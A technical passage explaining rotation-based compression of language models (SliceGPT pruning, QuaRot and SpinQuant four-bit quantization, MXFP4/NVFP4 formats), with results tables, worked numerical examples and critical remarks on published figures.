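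Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LaRoSA*, tested whether separate rotations help with activation sparsity, a related technique that skips the smallest coordinates of each token's vector instead of deleting the same ones for all tokens. With half the activations of Llama-3 8B set to zero, perplexity was 7.71 in the original basis, 7.76 with one shared PCA rotation and 7.22 with a separate rotation for each layer (an attention block and the feed-forward block after it). The shared rotation didn't help. Giving every block its own rotation lowered perplexity by only 0.01 more than giving each layer one, which suggests that SliceGPT might work with half as many skip matrices.

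Because SliceGPT uses a separate rotation for each block, a coordinate's index also no longer identifies the same direction throughout the model. Coordinate 531 is one direction from the embedding to the unembedding in the original model, but a different direction in every block of a sliced model.

### Results

The table shows WikiText-2 perplexity for three Llama-2 models and for OPT 66B, an older model from Meta. The last column gives results for SparseGPT, a competing method that zeroes two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern some GPUs can exploit.

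| Model | Unsliced | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | SparseGPT 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5.47 | 5.89 | 6.64 | 7.24 | 8.12 | 8.69 |
| Llama-2 13B | 4.88 | 5.21 | 5.81 | 6.30 | 6.99 | 7.07 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.32 | 3.69 | 4.25 | 4.60 | 5.05 | 4.98 |
| OPT 66B | 9.33 | 9.43 | 9.57 | 9.68 | 9.85 | 10.22 |

At 25% slicing, SliceGPT beats SparseGPT in all four models, though SparseGPT zeroes many more weights. Smaller unpruned models are a tougher comparison. Llama-2 13B at 25% slicing still has about 11 billion parameters, but its perplexity of 6.30 is worse than the intact 7B model's 5.47. At 30% slicing, even the 70B model, with 51.6 billion parameters left, does slightly worse than the intact 13B model. Ashkboos and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

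SliceGPT also reports average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. Random guessing would score about 35%. The sliced models below all have 25% of their width removed. Alpaca is a set of instructions with responses, and Phi-2 is a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

| Model | Unsliced | Calibrated on WikiText-2 | Calibrated on Alpaca | Alpaca, then fine-tuned on it |
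|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 69.0 | 55.5 | 60.9 | 63.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 76.6 | 69.8 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| Phi-2 | 72.2 | 54.5 | 62.5 | 65.2 |
| OPT 66B | 66.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | – |

The paper's headline result, that Llama-2 70B keeps 99% of its performance, comes from the last column. The model keeps 96% without fine-tuning, and 91% with WikiText-2 as the calibration text. Ashkboos and colleagues think Alpaca works better because it resembles the benchmarks, so some of the recovery may be specific to this kind of test. They found no fine-tuning settings that helped the OPT models.

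Unsliced Llama-2 70B needed seven 24 GB GPUs and took 252 milliseconds per token. With 25% slicing, it needed five GPUs and took 215 milliseconds. Total GPU time per token therefore fell from 1,764 to 1,075 GPU-milliseconds, or 61% of the original (the paper reports 64%). On 40 GB GPUs, it fell to 66%. Most of the saving comes from using fewer GPUs, since the time per token fell by only 12% to 15%. Ashkboos and colleagues note that their software was not optimized for serving, and that better software would help the unsliced model more.

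Slicing degrades newer models more. When Moriello and colleagues repeated the 25% experiment, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 7.50 for Llama-2 7B, but from 6.24 to 13.73 for Llama-3.1 8B. One likely reason is that Llama-3.1 spreads its activations over more directions. In *DOTResize*, Verma, Murray and Duh (2026) counted the principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance. Mistral 7B needed far fewer than Llama-3.1 8B in many early layers, and its performance also dropped much less at 20% slicing.

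### The baseline that failed

Ashkboos and colleagues had planned to compare SliceGPT with a simpler method that skips the rotation and deletes the columns or rows with the smallest norms. They dropped the comparison because deleting just a few columns raised WikiText-2 perplexity into the thousands. Guessing uniformly among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so a model with perplexity in the thousands is close to useless.

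The baseline selects dimensions by the norm of a column of weights, which doesn't measure the size of a coordinate, so the damage doesn't show that even the smallest coordinates of the stream are vital. A coordinate's contribution to a block is its value times the weights that read it. A coordinate with a value of 100 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 10, while one with a value of 1 and a weight of 1 contributes 1, but a rule based only on reading weights would delete the first. If the weights that read the outlier dimensions are small, the baseline may have deleted those dimensions first, which would explain the damage. This is a guess, but rerunning the baseline and checking which columns it deletes first would test it.

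Verma and colleagues tested a better version of the idea. They scored each coordinate by its average size on calibration text and let the choice of coordinates differ between layers.

| Llama-3.1 8B | 20% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest coordinates, original basis | 29.33 | 108.23 |
| SliceGPT | 11.25 | 19.42 |

The intact model scores 6.24, so this is a bad way to prune. Still, deleting about 800 small coordinates did far less harm than deleting the few columns in the original baseline, so the baseline result can't hold for small coordinates in general.

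DISP-LLM outperforms SliceGPT without any rotation, by training a small network to decide which dimensions each layer should use. In the comparison by Grishina and colleagues, Llama-2 7B had a perplexity of 6.80 after DISP-LLM removed 14% of its parameters, and 7.60 after SliceGPT removed 16%. The two runs are not perfectly matched, because DISP-LLM did not prune the embeddings, but they suggest that the original baseline failed mainly because of its selection rule and less because of its basis.

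These results don't show whether the model's own axes are special. PCA by construction finds the basis that best preserves squared length, so any other basis, trained or random, should do worse on that measure. In a randomly rotated model, each coordinate would mix everything in the stream, so deleting the smallest ones would do damage there too. An informative control would be to delete the smallest coordinates after a random rotation and check whether deleting them in the model's own axes does less damage. For interpretability, the baseline shows only that a coordinate isn't necessarily safe to ignore because its weights or typical values are small.

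### Is variance the right measure?

SliceGPT has a milder form of the same weakness, because it accounts for the size of the deleted part but not for what later layers do with it. In the two-vector example, the deleted direction held 2% of the squared length but all of the difference between the two vectors. A reading matrix with the row (1, −1) would give 1 for (4, 3) and −1 for (3, 4) before the deletion, but 0 for both afterward.

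An experiment in the original paper had already suggested that variance may not reliably measure importance. Ashkboos and colleagues discarded the same share of variance at each block, instead of the same number of dimensions, aiming for about 25% overall. This should have helped if variance measured importance. It improved all four OPT models they tried but hurt all three Llama-2 models, raising the 7B model's perplexity from 6.84 to 7.63.

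*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) gives a more extreme case from GPT-2. Two of the 768 directions hold 90% of the stream's variance after block 3, but keeping only those two ruins the model. SliceGPT keeps most of the directions, so this result is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. The paper proposes that importance is variance times sensitivity, where sensitivity is how much the output changes when the stream moves in a given direction. That seems right, but the paper then reports that sensitivity is about the same for all 768 dimensions and concludes that importance is spread broadly. This doesn't follow, because multiplying a concentrated variance by a constant leaves it concentrated.

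*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports that the direction that matters for next-token prediction is nearly orthogonal to the main variance axes. This is consistent with the account above, but a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal to those axes.

The best evidence comes from Thrash and colleagues, who built sensitivity into the pruning method and measured the result. They define a matrix H such that moving the stream by a small vector δ changes the model's output probabilities by about ½ δᵀHδ, measured as KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The estimated cost of deleting a single direction u is then

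(uᵀCu)(uᵀHu)

The first factor is SliceGPT's criterion and the second is the sensitivity. In the earlier example, the two directions had squared lengths of 49 and 1. If the output is 100 times as sensitive to the second direction, the products become 49 and 100, so we should delete the first direction instead.

There is no simple exact solution for many directions at once. Thrash and colleagues take the eigenvectors of τC + H/τ with the smallest eigenvalues, try five values of τ, and keep the set with the lowest estimated cost. They use one average H for all tokens in each layer and ignore interactions between tokens. If H is the same in all directions, the method reduces to SliceGPT.

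It gave lower perplexity than SliceGPT for all five instruction-tuned models tested, at every level of slicing. The largest gains came at high compression. At 30% slicing, Llama-3.2 3B had a perplexity of 30.14 instead of 57.17, compared with 11.76 for the unsliced model. Calibration took slightly longer, at 74 minutes instead of 63 for Llama-3.1 8B.

So variance alone is the wrong criterion, but replacing it recovers only part of the accuracy lost to slicing. In the same 3B model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 60.6 before slicing, 47.4 with SliceGPT and 49.4 with the new method. On grade-school arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B fell from 85.3% to 63.3% with SliceGPT at 25%, and to 65.8% with the new method. Running 10,000 more optimization steps per location to find better directions barely changed the results. The approximations behind H may be too crude, or these models may use most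 of their width.

### Other ways to use the rotation

Verma and colleagues merge the removed directions into the remaining ones instead of discarding them. Applied after SliceGPT's rotation, merging lowered the perplexity of Llama-3.1 8B at 20% slicing from 11.25 to 10.24, but raised that of Mistral 7B from 6.76 to 6.98. Their merging matrices are not orthogonal, and only rotations commute with RMSNorm, so they split each matrix into an orthogonal factor, which acts before the normalization, and a remainder, which acts after it and is folded into the weights.

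Grishina and colleagues look for rotations that make the weight matrices easy to write in a compact form, such as a sum of Kronecker products, without deleting anything from the stream. (A Kronecker product builds a large matrix from copies of a small one, each multiplied by one entry of a second small matrix.) The method alternates between finding the best compact matrices for the current rotation and the best rotation for the current compact matrices. Finding the rotation is a version of the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which gives the method its name. SliceGPT is a special case in which the compact form is a matrix with a block of zeros and errors in the matrices that read from the stream are ignored.

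With about 15% of its parameters removed by ProcrustesGPT, Llama-2 7B had a perplexity of 6.54 and an average benchmark accuracy of 64.6. SliceGPT gave 7.60 and 54.6 at a similar size. The advantage disappears under heavier compression. With 36% of the parameters removed, the Kronecker version of ProcrustesGPT had a perplexity of 19.55, compared with 10.92 for DISP-LLM, which uses no rotation.

ProcrustesGPT also needs skip matrices, but it never slices them, so they stay orthogonal and can be stored with about half as many numbers. SliceGPT can't save this space because a piece cut out of an orthogonal matrix is generally not orthogonal.

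Moriello and colleagues use the ordering of principal components. If one stores the fully rotated model, one can choose at run time how many coordinates to use, and each narrower version is contained in the wider ones. A naive implementation reduces accuracy, because each block's rotation is computed from full-width inputs that it won't receive when the model runs narrow. At 25% slicing, Llama-3.1 8B scored 18.69, compared with 13.73 for a SliceGPT model made for that width. Calibrating on several widths at once and then correcting the value matrices in the attention blocks lowered the score to 14.19.

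*TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) also sparsifies activations in the rotated basis. It skips fewer coordinates in the blocks most sensitive to skipping, and lets the number vary slightly from token to token. With 70% of activations skipped in Llama-3 8B, its perplexity on web text was 21.55, against 27.78 for an earlier method that also rotates the stream and 24.09 for one that doesn't.

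## QuaRot: rotating a model so that four bits suffice

Rotating a model doesn't change its output as long as the arithmetic is exact. But rounding acts on each coordinate separately, so a model can stay accurate after coarse rounding in one basis but not in another. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotated Llama-2 models into a basis without outlier coordinates, then rounded the weights, activations and attention cache to four bits.

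### Rounding to four bits

Quantization stores a group of numbers as small integers that share one step size. Symmetric four-bit rounding uses the integers from −7 to 7. The step Δ is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7, and each number becomes the nearest multiple of the step:

Δ = max|xᵢ| / 7,  x̂ᵢ = Δ · round(xᵢ / Δ)

For x = (14, 0.8, −0.8, 0.4), the largest coordinate sets the step to 2. Then 14 is exactly 7 steps, but the other three values are less than half a step from zero, so they round to zero. The squared error is 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 1.44.

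Now rotate the vector first, with the matrix

H₄ = ½ [[1, 1, 1, 1], [1, −1, 1, −1], [1, 1, −1, −1], [1, −1, −1, 1]]

The result is (7.2, 6.0, 7.6, 7.2), which has the same length but no outlier. The step falls to 7.6/7 ≈ 1.09, the rounded vector is (7.6, 6.51, 7.6, 7.6), and the squared error is about 0.58. Rotating back gives (14.66, 0.54, −0.54, 0.54). The three small values are nonzero again and have the right signs, and most of the error is now in the large value.

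The same rotation can also create an outlier. H₄ is its own inverse, so if the model's vector had been (7.2, 6.0, 7.6, 7.2), rotating it would have produced the vector with the outlier. Rotation helps in practice because trained models have their extreme values along the coordinate axes.

Four-bit weights use a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones. If the activations, the vectors that the weights multiply, are also four-bit, a GPU can do the multiplication in integers, which is much faster. Activations are harder to quantize than weights because they contain the outliers.

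### Hadamard matrices and incoherence

H₄ is a Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size, 1/√d. (Many texts leave out this factor and write the entries as 1 and −1.) Larger ones come from a doubling rule:

H₂d = (1/√2) [[H_d, H_d], [H_d, −H_d]]

Every input coordinate has the same weight in every output coordinate, apart from the sign, so a lone outlier shrinks by a factor of 64 at a width of 4,096. The doubling rule also gives a fast algorithm that needs about d log₂ d additions, or 49,152 at this width, compared with 16.8 million multiplications for an ordinary matrix product.

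A randomized Hadamard matrix first flips the sign of each input coordinate at random. The flips make it very unlikely that any given vector will line up with a row of the matrix. Without them, a vector whose coordinates are all equal would end up entirely in the first output coordinate.

The doubling rule only produces matrices whose sizes are powers of two. For other widths, QuaRot combines one of these with a known Hadamard matrix of another size, such as 172 for the 11,008 neurons in a feed-forward block of Llama-2 7B. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) lists widths that QuaRot's construction can't rotate with a single matrix, such as 10,944 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the software rotates smaller blocks separately. Other constructions can supply a full-width matrix. In a four-bit test, a model with such a matrix lost 6.2 percentage points on a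 trivia benchmark, compared with 12.4 with separate blocks, though this was for the best of three random seeds.

QuaRot took the idea of rotating before rounding from QuIP, a 2023 method by Chee and colleagues that quantizes only the weights. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs*, recount, QuIP multiplied each weight matrix on both sides by structured orthogonal matrices, and its successor QuIP# switched to Hadamard matrices, which are faster. QuIP measures outliers by the number

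μ = √(mn) · max|W_ij| / ‖W‖

where W has m rows and n columns, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In words, μ is the largest entry divided by the root-mean-square entry. Its minimum is 1, when all entries have the same size. Confusingly, a matrix with a small μ counts as "incoherent", and lowering μ is called incoherence processing. For the four-number example, the same ratio falls from 1.99 to 1.08.

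*OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) proves a worst-case bound on the error from rounding a weight matrix to b bits with a single step size. The bound is proportional to μ²/(2ᵇ − 1)², so halving μ cuts it by a factor of 4, nearly as much as going from three bits to four, which cuts it by a factor of 4.6.

The benefit can be large at very low precision. *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey by Jokar (2026), reports that Llama-2 70B with two-bit weights has a perplexity of 123.9 with QuIP's rounding method alone and 6.33 with QuIP's incoherence processing added. That processing also includes rescaling, a random reordering and a different choice of range, so the improvement isn't due to rotation alone.

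### Which rotations fold into the weights

QuIP# has to undo its rotations while the model runs, which takes two Hadamard transforms for every weight matrix. QuaRot avoids most of this computation by using the invariance theorem from SliceGPT. The table lists QuaRot's rotations.

| What QuaRot rotates | Folds into the weights? | What prevents folding |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | yes | – |
| Values, within each head | yes | – |
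| Head outputs, across heads | no | each head has its own attention weights |
| Feed-forward hidden vector | no | the nonlinearity |
| Queries and keys | no | the rotary position encoding |

QuaRot first folds the normalization gains into the matrices that read from the residual stream, then rotates the stream with one randomized Hadamard matrix R, shared by all blocks. The rotation preserves the length of the stream's large component but spreads it across coordinates, so the rotated stream has no outlier coordinates.

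The stream's rotation cancels at the input of each block, so the vectors inside the block keep their own outliers, and QuaRot needs further rotations for them. A rotation adds no computation at run time if a weight matrix comes just before the place where we want rotated vectors and no operation in between treats the coordinates differently.

The values in an attention head meet this condition. The head computes a weighted average of the value vectors v_t of many tokens, with the same weight a_t for every coordinate of a given vector, so

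Σ a_t (H v_t) = H Σ a_t v_t

The value matrix can therefore absorb H, and the writing matrix W_O can absorb its inverse. This works only within a head, because each head averages with different weights, and mixing the values of two heads beforehand would combine numbers that need different weights. QuaRot mixes the heads after the averaging, when no matrix is left to absorb the rotation, so the rotation must run as an extra operation.

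In the feed-forward block, the nonlinearity comes between the reading matrices and the hidden vector. A rotation can't pass through it, as the ReLU example showed, so QuaRot applies a fast Hadamard transform after the nonlinearity, just before rounding, and folds the inverse into the writing matrix (the down-projection). With the stream's rotation included, that matrix becomes R W_out Hᵀ.

Queries and keys have a matrix before them, but rotary position encoding comes in between. It turns pairs of coordinates through angles that depend on the token's position. Write this operation as P_t for position t. Folding H into the key matrix would produce P_t H k, while the model needs H P_t k. These differ because H mixes pairs that turn at different speeds. So QuaRot rotates both vectors after the encoding, and the score doesn't change:

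(H P_s q) · (H P_t k) = (P_s q) · (P_t k)

This happens only once per key, when the key enters the cache of past keys and values that the model rereads for every new token.

Ashkboos and colleagues count one and a half Hadamard transforms per layer, with a full one before the down-projection and half of one across the heads. This count apparently leaves out the transforms on the queries and keys.

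As its last step, QuaRot quantizes the model. For the weights, it uses GPTQ, an existing method that rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error so far. It gives each token's activation vector its own scale, computed at inference time from 0.9 times the vector's largest value, so the largest values are clipped. Keys and values are quantized in groups of 128 numbers, with one scale per group. The queries and the residual stream stay in higher precision, and only the copies of the stream that enter a weight matrix are rounded.

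### Results on Llama-2 and Llama-3

The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity with weights and activations in four bits. For QuaRot, the cache has four bits too.

| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized (16 bits) | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant | 83.12 | 35.88 | – |
| OmniQuant | 14.26 | 12.30 | – |
| QUIK, with 256 outlier coordinates in higher precision | 8.87 | 7.78 | 6.91 |
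| QuaRot, simple rounding of weights | 8.37 | 6.09 | 4.14 |
| QuaRot, GPTQ | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |

This was a large advance in 2024, though the gap to SmoothQuant overstates it somewhat. SmoothQuant, which divides each activation coordinate by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by it, had worked well at eight bits. Its four-bit figures come from the OmniQuant paper, not from a new run under QuaRot's conditions. QUIK is a fairer comparison, and QuaRot beats it without treating any coordinate separately.

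On six multiple-choice and word-prediction tests, the 70B model's average score fell from 77.1 to 76.0 and the 7B model's from 69.8 to 65.6. Quantizing to eight bits caused almost no loss, even with simple rounding and no calibration text. Perplexity was 5.50 for the 7B model and 3.33 for the 70B model.

However, eight bits are not always enough without a rotation. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (Shashank, 2026) describes a chip that uses a single quantization step size for each whole array of activations. This failed on t5-small, a 60-million-parameter model, because of outliers in its residual stream. Folding in a randomized Hadamard rotation improved the signal-to-noise ratio by about 11 decibels at every layer, reducing the squared error to about a twelfth.

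Rotation helps the weights as well as the activations. When Ashkboos and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize only the weights of Llama-2 70B to two bits, the perplexity was 25.30 without the rotation and 5.60 with it. In the cache, keys need more precision than values. The 7B model had a perplexity of 5.75 with four-bit keys and two-bit values, but 8.06 with two-bit keys and four-bit values.

Llama-3 models lose much more. Perplexity rose from 6.14 to 8.16 for Llama-3 8B and from 2.86 to 6.66 for Llama-3 70B, whose average accuracy fell from 79.9 to 69.2. The often-repeated figure that a 70B model keeps 99% of its accuracy in four bits applies only to Llama-2.

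Ashkboos and colleagues measured speed on single transformer blocks with an RTX 3090 GPU. Processing a prompt was about twice as fast as in 16 bits for the 7B model and up to 3.3 times as fast for the 70B model. The extra Hadamard transform made the down-projection take 1% to 7% longer. Peak memory while generating text fell by a factor of 3.6 to 3.9. But reading the four-bit cache was slower than reading a 16-bit one for batches of up to eight sequences, because the conversion takes more time than the smaller cache saves.

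QuaRot also improved when smaller groups of numbers each had their own step. For the 7B model, perplexity fell from 6.10 to 5.93 with groups of 128 and to 5.88 with groups of 64.

### Formats with a scale for each small block

Recent GPUs support formats that take this further. Their four-bit numbers are floating-point numbers with magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, rather than evenly spaced integers. In MXFP4, an open standard, each group of 32 neighbouring numbers shares a scale, which must be a power of two. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, each group has 16 numbers, and the scale is an 8-bit floating-point number. Including the scales, MXFP4 averages 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 averages 4.5.

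The power-of-two rule is crude. A block whose largest value is 7.9 gets a scale of 1, so that value is cut to 6. A block with a maximum of 4.1 gets the same scale and leaves the top of the range unused.

In these formats, an outlier reduces the precision of at most 31 or 15 neighbours, so a rotation has less to fix. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, tested Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with both weights and activations in four bits. The table shows the model's average score on four benchmarks. The unquantized model scores 78.9.

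| Method | Integers, blocks of 32 | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 73.1 | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| Rotation within small blocks | 74.8 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| QuaRot's global rotation, simple rounding | – | 74.1 | 62.9 |
| GPTQ, no rotation | 73.2 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| GPTQ, block rotation and tuned scales | – | 75.8 | 73.7 |

For MXFP4, QuaRot's rotation is more than six points worse than no rotation, while a rotation confined to small blocks helps. For NVFP4 with simple rounding, either kind of rotation is about 0.6 points worse than none, a small gap but larger than the difference of about 0.3 points between repeated NVFP4 runs.

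*Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) reports the same failure on other models. With simple rounding, a global rotation raised the perplexity of Llama-2 7B from 7.08 to 13.09. With GPTQ, the same rotation lowered it from 6.56 to 6.29. Rotating each block of 32 values separately worked better. Llama-3 8B with GPTQ had a perplexity of 7.14 with block rotations and 7.68 with a global rotation. A matrix made of separate block rotations is still orthogonal, so the rotation of the residual stream can be folded into the weights as before.

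According to the paper, a global rotation spreads the energy of a few outliers over all the blocks, most of which had no outliers. More than 70% of the blocks without outliers end up with larger scales, and so with coarser rounding. We can see the effect by placing one such block, (0.7, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4), next to the earlier vector (14, 0.8, −0.8, 0.4). Each block of four has its own step, and for simplicity the integers run from −7 to 7.

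| Rotation | Squared error, outlier block | Squared error, quiet block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 |
| H₄ on each block | 0.58 | 0.001 | 0.59 |
| H₈ on both together | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The global rotation raises the quiet block's error about sixtyfold compared with separate rotations. But it gives the lowest total error of the three, so inflated scales can't be the whole explanation. Jokar similarly argues in general terms that with perfect flattening, global and block rotations would have the same total error, which leaves the collapse on MXFP4 unexplained.

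One possibility is that errors in blocks without outliers affect the model's output more. Jokar cites measurements by Ordentlich and Polyanskiy on one Llama-3 8B matrix, where activations and weights tended to be large on different coordinates. If the outlier activations are multiplied by small weights, errors in those activations do little damage, and a global rotation replaces them with errors that do more. Nobody seems to have checked whether this explains the MXFP4 results.

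The collapse isn't universal either. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) tested six Llama and Qwen models and found that even a full-width rotation helped MXFP4 on average, though less than rotating blocks of 16 or 32. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement. Egiazarian and colleagues found that QuaRot's rotation lowered scores by 11 to 12 points on arithmetic and on a broad knowledge test, but by less than 2 points on two commonsense tests. Frumkin and colleagues averaged over five commonsense tests.

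The two studies agree about block rotations. In the newer study, rotating blocks of 32 added 1.17 points for MXFP4 and subtracted 0.45 for NVFP4. These are averages over many settings, and four of the six best NVFP4 configurations still included some rotation.

NVFP4 gains so little for three reasons. First, its grid is fine near zero and coarse further out, so it already handles outliers better than an integer grid does. When Jokar tested activations from a 1.1-billion-parameter model in groups of 128, a Hadamard rotation improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 6.2 decibels with an integer grid but only 2.8 with the floating-point one, and after rotation the two were practically equal. Second, NVFP4's blocks of 16 contain fewer extreme values than larger groups do. Third, as Egiazarian and colleagues point out, its precise scale preserves the largest value in a block almost exactly, and rotation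 loses this advantage, as when 14 became 14.66 in the first example.

Rotation often increases the error in vectors that are already flat, meaning their values are similar in magnitude. In *FlagRot*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2026) cut cached keys into pieces of 32 numbers and compared the largest value in each piece with its root-mean-square. This ratio is about 2.3 for Gaussian numbers, and rotation moves every piece toward that value, whether it starts above or below. Rotation increased the error in about two thirds of the pieces in the flattest tenth and about one sixth of those in the spikiest tenth. Their method therefore stores each piece rotated or unrotated, whichever causes the smaller estimated error in attention. At 2.5 bits per number, this reduced the KL divergence between the outputs of twelve models and those of their 16-bit originals by about a third.

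Developers have also used rotations selectively in training. According to Jokar, NVIDIA's recipe for training in NVFP4 applies a 16-wide randomized Hadamard rotation only when computing the weight gradients, because rotating the inputs of the forward pass made the model worse. The recipe in *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) also uses a 16-wide rotation, but without the random signs, which could make training less stable.

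Jokar found that the leading mixture-of-experts models released with four-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 don't use rotation, while some other developers have published rotated versions of their own models. The NVFP4 releases that also round activations to four bits don't mention a rotation.

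## SpinQuant: choosing the rotation by optimization

QuaRot draws its rotation at random, and some draws work much better than others. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) rotated Llama-2 7B in 100 random ways, rounded each version's weights and activations to four bits, and measured average accuracy on eight commonsense reasoning tests. The best version scored 13 points higher than the worst. With random Hadamard matrices, the gap was 6 points. All these models compute the same function before rounding, so the differences in accuracy come from the rounding. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the rotation instead of drawing it at random.

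### Why equivalent models round differently

A rotated and quantized layer computes

Q(W Rᵀ) Q(R x)

where Q rounds each number to the grid. Without Q, the two rotations would cancel. With it, they cancel only approximately, and the error depends on where the axes lie.

A small change in the rotation can noticeably change the rounding error. In the earlier four-number example, rotating (14, 0.8, −0.8, 0.4) with H₄ before rounding reduced the squared error from 1.44 to 0.58. If we flip the sign of the last number before applying H₄, the combined operation is still a Hadamard rotation, but the rotated vector becomes (6.8, 6.4, 8.0, 6.8) and the squared error falls to 0.22.

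The 13-point and 6-point gaps separate the best and worst of 100 draws, which for a bell curve lie about five standard deviations apart. In a test with simple rounding, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 49.4 ± 2.8 for random rotations and 59.0 ± 1.0 for Hadamard matrices. If the ± values are standard deviations, we would expect gaps of about 14 and 5 points, close to the observed ones. Two typical Hadamard draws therefore differ by only about one point, while switching from a random rotation to a Hadamard matrix gains almost ten on average.

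Hadamard matrices do better than random rotations because they spread a lone outlier evenly across all coordinates. In a random rotation of width 4,096, the largest entry in a column is typically about 3.8 times the root-mean-square entry. With a lone outlier, the rounding step would therefore be about 3.8 times as coarse after a random rotation as after a Hadamard rotation.

### The four rotations

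SpinQuant rotates the model in four places.

| Rotation | What it rotates | How SpinQuant chooses it | At run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | residual stream, the same for the whole model | learned | folded into the weights |
| R₂ | values within each head, separate for each layer | learned | folded into the weights |
| R₃ | queries and keys, after the position encoding | fixed Hadamard matrix | extra operation |
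| R₄ | hidden vector of each feed-forward block | fixed Hadamard matrix | extra operation |

Liu and colleagues learn only the rotations that fold into the weights. The model has to apply R₃ and R₄ to every token, so these stay Hadamard matrices, which have a fast algorithm that a learned matrix would lack. In Llama-2 7B, a learned R₄ would take 121 million multiplications per token in each layer, almost as many as the feed-forward block.

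### Gradient descent on rotations

SpinQuant chooses R₁ and R₂ to minimize the quantized model's loss in predicting the next token on some calibration text. The original weights stay fixed. The rounding has to be in place during this training, because in full precision the loss is the same for every rotation and its gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues confirm this algebraically for a single layer. The gradient is a difference of two terms, which cancel exactly unless rounding has changed the weights or the activations. (Rounding is a step function with zero slope almost everywhere, so their formula treats its slope as 1.)

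An ordinary gradient step would turn R into a matrix that is no longer orthogonal, and folding that matrix into the weights would change the model's function. SpinQuant avoids this with Cayley SGD, a method from *Efficient Riemannian Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold via the Cayley Transform* (2020). Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to R, and α the step size. Leaving out momentum, the update is

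Y = ½ (R Gᵀ − G Rᵀ)

R_new = (I − A)⁻¹ (I + A) R, where A = (α/2) Y

(The SpinQuant paper prints Y with the opposite sign, which would increase the loss. The 2020 algorithm starts from −G, as here.)

Transposing Y only flips its sign, so Aᵀ = −A. Write C for the factor (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Its transpose is (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, and therefore

CᵀC = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹(I − A)⁻¹(I + A) = I

The last step works because all four factors are built from A alone, so they commute. C is therefore orthogonal, and so is its product with the orthogonal matrix R. I − A is always invertible because a matrix with Aᵀ = −A has only imaginary or zero eigenvalues, never 1.

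In two dimensions, if R is the identity and A = [[0, −0.5], [0.5, 0]], then C is [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]], a rotation by 53 degrees. A plain step of the same size would give I + 2A = [[1, −1], [1, 1]], which stretches every vector by a factor of 1.41. In large models, the software approximates the inverse by repeated matrix multiplication, and each update takes about twice as long as a plain one.

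### What the learned rotation gained

Liu and colleagues started from random Hadamard matrices and trained for 100 iterations on 800 samples from WikiText-2. Training took about half an hour for Llama-3 8B and 3.5 hours for Llama-2 70B. Cutting the samples to 128 or doubling the iterations gave the same perplexity. The learned rotation for Llama-2 7B beat the best of the 100 random draws of either kind. The starting point hardly mattered. With simple rounding, training raised accuracy to 61.6 when it started from random rotations and to 61.8 when it started from Hadamard matrices.

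Leaving the weights in 16 bits while training the rotation helped about as much as the training itself. With GPTQ applied to its weights afterward, the final model scored 64.1, compared with 61.0 when both weights and activations were in four bits during training. GPTQ corrects much of the weight error, so the rotation can be optimized mainly for the activations.

With weights, activations and cache all in four bits, Llama-2 7B scored 64.0 with SpinQuant, compared with 66.9 at full precision. On Llama-3 8B, which scores 69.6 at full precision, SpinQuant reached 65.5 and QuaRot 63.3. With simple rounding instead of GPTQ, SpinQuant reached 64.1 and QuaRot 58.6.

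Learning the rotations accounts for only a small part of the total benefit. The next table separates the effect of learning from that of the run-time rotations, again for Llama-3 8B with everything in four bits.

| | R₁ and R₂ only | All four rotations |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ and R₂ random Hadamard | 50.0 | 63.9 |
| R₁ and R₂ learned | 52.6 | 65.5 |

The run-time rotations add about 13 points, and learning adds about 2. The paper also reports a much larger gain from learning, 16.2 points on Mistral 7B, but that number is probably a mistake. The two scores listed for random Hadamard matrices with all four rotations, 52.7 and 52.4, are identical to those for learned rotations without R₃ and R₄. In every other comparison in that table, learning adds 0.9 to 3.3 points.

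The comparison on Llama-3 70B also needs some caution. Liu and colleagues report a perplexity of 20.2 for QuaRot and 5.5 for SpinQuant, but the QuaRot paper reported 6.66 for its own method.

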